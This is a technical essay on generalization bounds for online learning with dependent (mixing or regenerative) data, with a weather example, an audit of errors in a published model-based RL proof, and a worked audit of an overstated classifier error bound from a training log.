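Agarwal and Duchi (2011), in *The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data*, give an example that can be restated in terms of weather. Each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.9, and otherwise a fair coin decides between rain and sun. The two models, "always rain" and "always sun", each have a long-run risk of 1/2. A learner that switches every day to the model matching yesterday's weather is wrong on only 5% of days. After 10,000 days its bound is about 0.062, which is correct for a learner that keeps switching, but any single iterate,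 once frozen, is wrong half the time in the long run.

One can detect the problem by scoring old models on new examples. In the weather example, a one-day-old model has an error rate of 5%, a ten-day-old model 33% and a 44-day-old model 49.5%. Older models may also do worse because they had less training, so the clearest test is to freeze several models and track each one's loss over the next examples. With independent data, this loss stays level on average.

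The usual fix assumes that the process is *mixing*, meaning that the past gradually stops affecting the future. Agarwal and Duchi measure this with a coefficient $\phi(k)$, which is twice the most that knowing the past can change the probability of any event $k$ steps later. In the weather example, $\phi(k) = 0.9^k$. They compare each iterate with the example $\tau$ steps ahead, whose distribution is almost the long-run one. They then split the rounds into $\tau$ interleaved sequences, each nearly a martingale, and apply the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality to each.

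The training log contains only the losses one step ahead. To connect the two, the proof requires a *stable* learner, whose parameters move by at most $\kappa(t)$ in round $t$. Suppose the loss is convex with values between 0 and $GB$, the parameter region has diameter $B$, and no gradient is longer than $G$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess risk of the averaged model is at most

$$\frac{\text{Regret}_n}{n} + \frac{(\tau-1)G}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n\kappa(t) + 2GB\,\sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{n}\ln\frac{\tau}{\delta}} + GB\,\phi(\tau) + \frac{2(\tau-1)GB}{n}.$$

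The weather learner is unstable because it switches from one model to the other whenever the weather changes. For a typical gradient method, $\kappa(t)$ is at most $B/\sqrt{t}$. With $GB = 1$, $\tau = 44$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the same mixing as the weather, the terms after the regret add up to 1.37 for 10,000 rounds, which is too large to be useful, and to 0.145 for a million rounds.

A trainer who can record extra losses does not need stability. Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, prove a bound for models chosen from data at least $d$ steps old. Applied to a log that scores $h_{t-d}$ on $Z_t$, with losses between 0 and 1, it gives a margin of

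$$\phi_d + \sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\phi_d$ limits how far a model's expected loss $d$ steps ahead can fall below its long-run risk. In the weather example with $d = 44$ and 10,000 days, the delayed losses average 0.495 and the bound is 0.66. The run is worth about $n/d$ independent examples.

Abélès and colleagues use this delay to extend the *generalisation game*, which Lugosi and Neu introduced in 2023 to bound the overfitting of any learning algorithm's final output. In each round, an imaginary online learner chooses a distribution over models, and the cost of a model is its loss on $Z_t$ minus its risk. With independent data, these costs have mean zero given the history. The gap between the real algorithm's risk and its training loss equals the imaginary learner's regret per round, measured against the real output, minus the imaginary learner's average cost. The proof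 needs only a bound on this regret, so nobody has to run the imaginary learner. With dependent data, the costs no longer have mean zero given the history, so Abélès and colleagues let the learner see each cost only $d$ rounds later. *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi, 2024) keeps the game without a delay and requires the imaginary learner to be stable instead. It proves that exponential weights meets this condition for losses that change smoothly enough.

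Trying a few values in any formula helps catch misprints. Their Lemma 12 also has $\ln(\tau\delta)$ where the theorem correctly has $\ln(\tau/\delta)$. With the misprint, the margin would shrink as one demanded more confidence, and for $\tau\delta < 1$ it would be the square root of a negative number.

All these bounds need a mixing rate, and Chatterjee and colleagues note that there is no practical way to find it for an unknown process. An assumed rate therefore needs justification from outside the data. *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (Banerjee and Alquier, 2026) avoids the problem for processes that visibly restart from time to time, as a queue does whenever it empties. The cycles between restarts are independent, though examples within a cycle may depend on each other. For a fixed model, the bound uses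 the observed cycle lengths, and its only unknown term concerns unusually long cycles. If the mean cycle length is $m$, then $n$ observations are equivalent to about $n/m$ independent ones.

### An exercise with a published proof

Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, train a simulator of an environment and use it to choose actions. The current policy collects new data in every round, so the data depend on the history. The simulator's loss is the absolute difference between the expected value it predicts for the next state and the value that occurs, where a state's value is the total future cost from that state. Lemma B.2 in their appendix converts regret into a bound on the expected losses of the iterates. The lemma and the analysis that uses it contain several errors, not all of them harmless.

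The lemma describes the examples as independent and identically distributed, but its formula allows each input to depend on all earlier ones. The formula is right for this setting, and the martingale argument works without any stronger assumption.

The comparator $h^*$ minimises the sum of expected losses over the run, so it is random, like the comparators discussed earlier. The appendix still treats the difference between the learner's gap and the comparator's gap as a martingale difference. It then takes a union bound over the whole class, which repairs the proof if the class is finite.

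In the lemma's conclusion, the martingale term has the wrong sign and is missing its summation. Neither error matters, because the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality gives the same bound on the sum in both directions.

The final bound is printed as proportional to $T^{1/2}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so it gets worse with more data. This is a misprint, because the sample size in the following lines corresponds to $T^{-1/2}$. The same step also omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future costs. The paper's proof of Theorem A.2 includes this factor when it converts prediction errors into costs. For $\gamma = 0.99$, restoring it makes the bound 100 times as large and the required number of rounds 10,000 times as large.

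The most serious error is that the proof drops the comparator's loss because it assumes that the class contains the true simulator. If the next state's value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the true simulator predicts 1/2 and has a loss of 1/2 every time, so the average loss cannot shrink to zero. The argument therefore works only if the environment is deterministic. Squared loss would avoid this problem, because the randomness adds the same amount to every simulator's expected loss and cancels in the comparison. The true simulator is also fixed before the run, so comparing the learner with it needs no union bound.

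### Auditing a training log

Suppose a company trains a classifier on 20,000 customer emails, each drawn independently from its mail. Training makes two passes through the emails, using one per round. The team reports that "with 95% confidence, our final model misclassifies at most 4.5% of incoming email". It based this bound on the last 30,000 rounds because the training curve appeared to level off there. The classifier made 1,140 mistakes in those rounds, an average of 0.038, and the team added a margin of 0.007 to get 0.045.

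An auditor reads the code and finds that it logs each loss after the update. The team kept the random seed and data order, so the auditor repeats the first pass and records each loss before the update.

| Rounds | Mistakes in the team's log | Mistakes recorded before the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | 750 | 900 |
| 5,001–10,000 | 480 | 600 |
| 10,001–15,000 | 390 | 500 |
| 15,001–20,000 | 350 | 450 |
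| 20,001–40,000 (second pass) | 400 | not used |

The second pass reuses data, so the auditor keeps only rounds 10,001 to 20,000 of the team's window. The team chose the start of the window after seeing the curve, so the auditor divides the failure probability among the four possible starting points in the first pass. There are only four because the team kept totals only for blocks of 5,000 rounds. The auditor also learns that the team removed every email with an attachment. These make up 4% of the company's mail, and the auditor counts them all as mistakes.

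| Correction | Average loss | Margin | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's claim | 0.038 | 0.0071 | 0.045 |
| Leave out the second pass | 0.074 | 0.0122 | 0.086 |
| Use losses recorded before the update | 0.095 | 0.0122 | 0.107 |
| Allow for four possible windows | 0.095 | 0.0148 | 0.110 |
| Count emails with attachments as mistakes | – | – | 0.145 |

The last figure is $0.96 \times 0.1098 + 0.04$, and it applies to the models from rounds 10,001 to 20,000 of the repeated run. From the log alone, the team can say with 95% confidence that a model drawn at random from those 10,000 rounds has an expected error rate of at most 14.5% on incoming email. The log gives no bound on the error of the final model, which also trained on the second pass. To make a claim about that model, the team would have to test it on new emails, including those with attachments. Testing it on 5,000 such emails would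 give a margin of 0.017.
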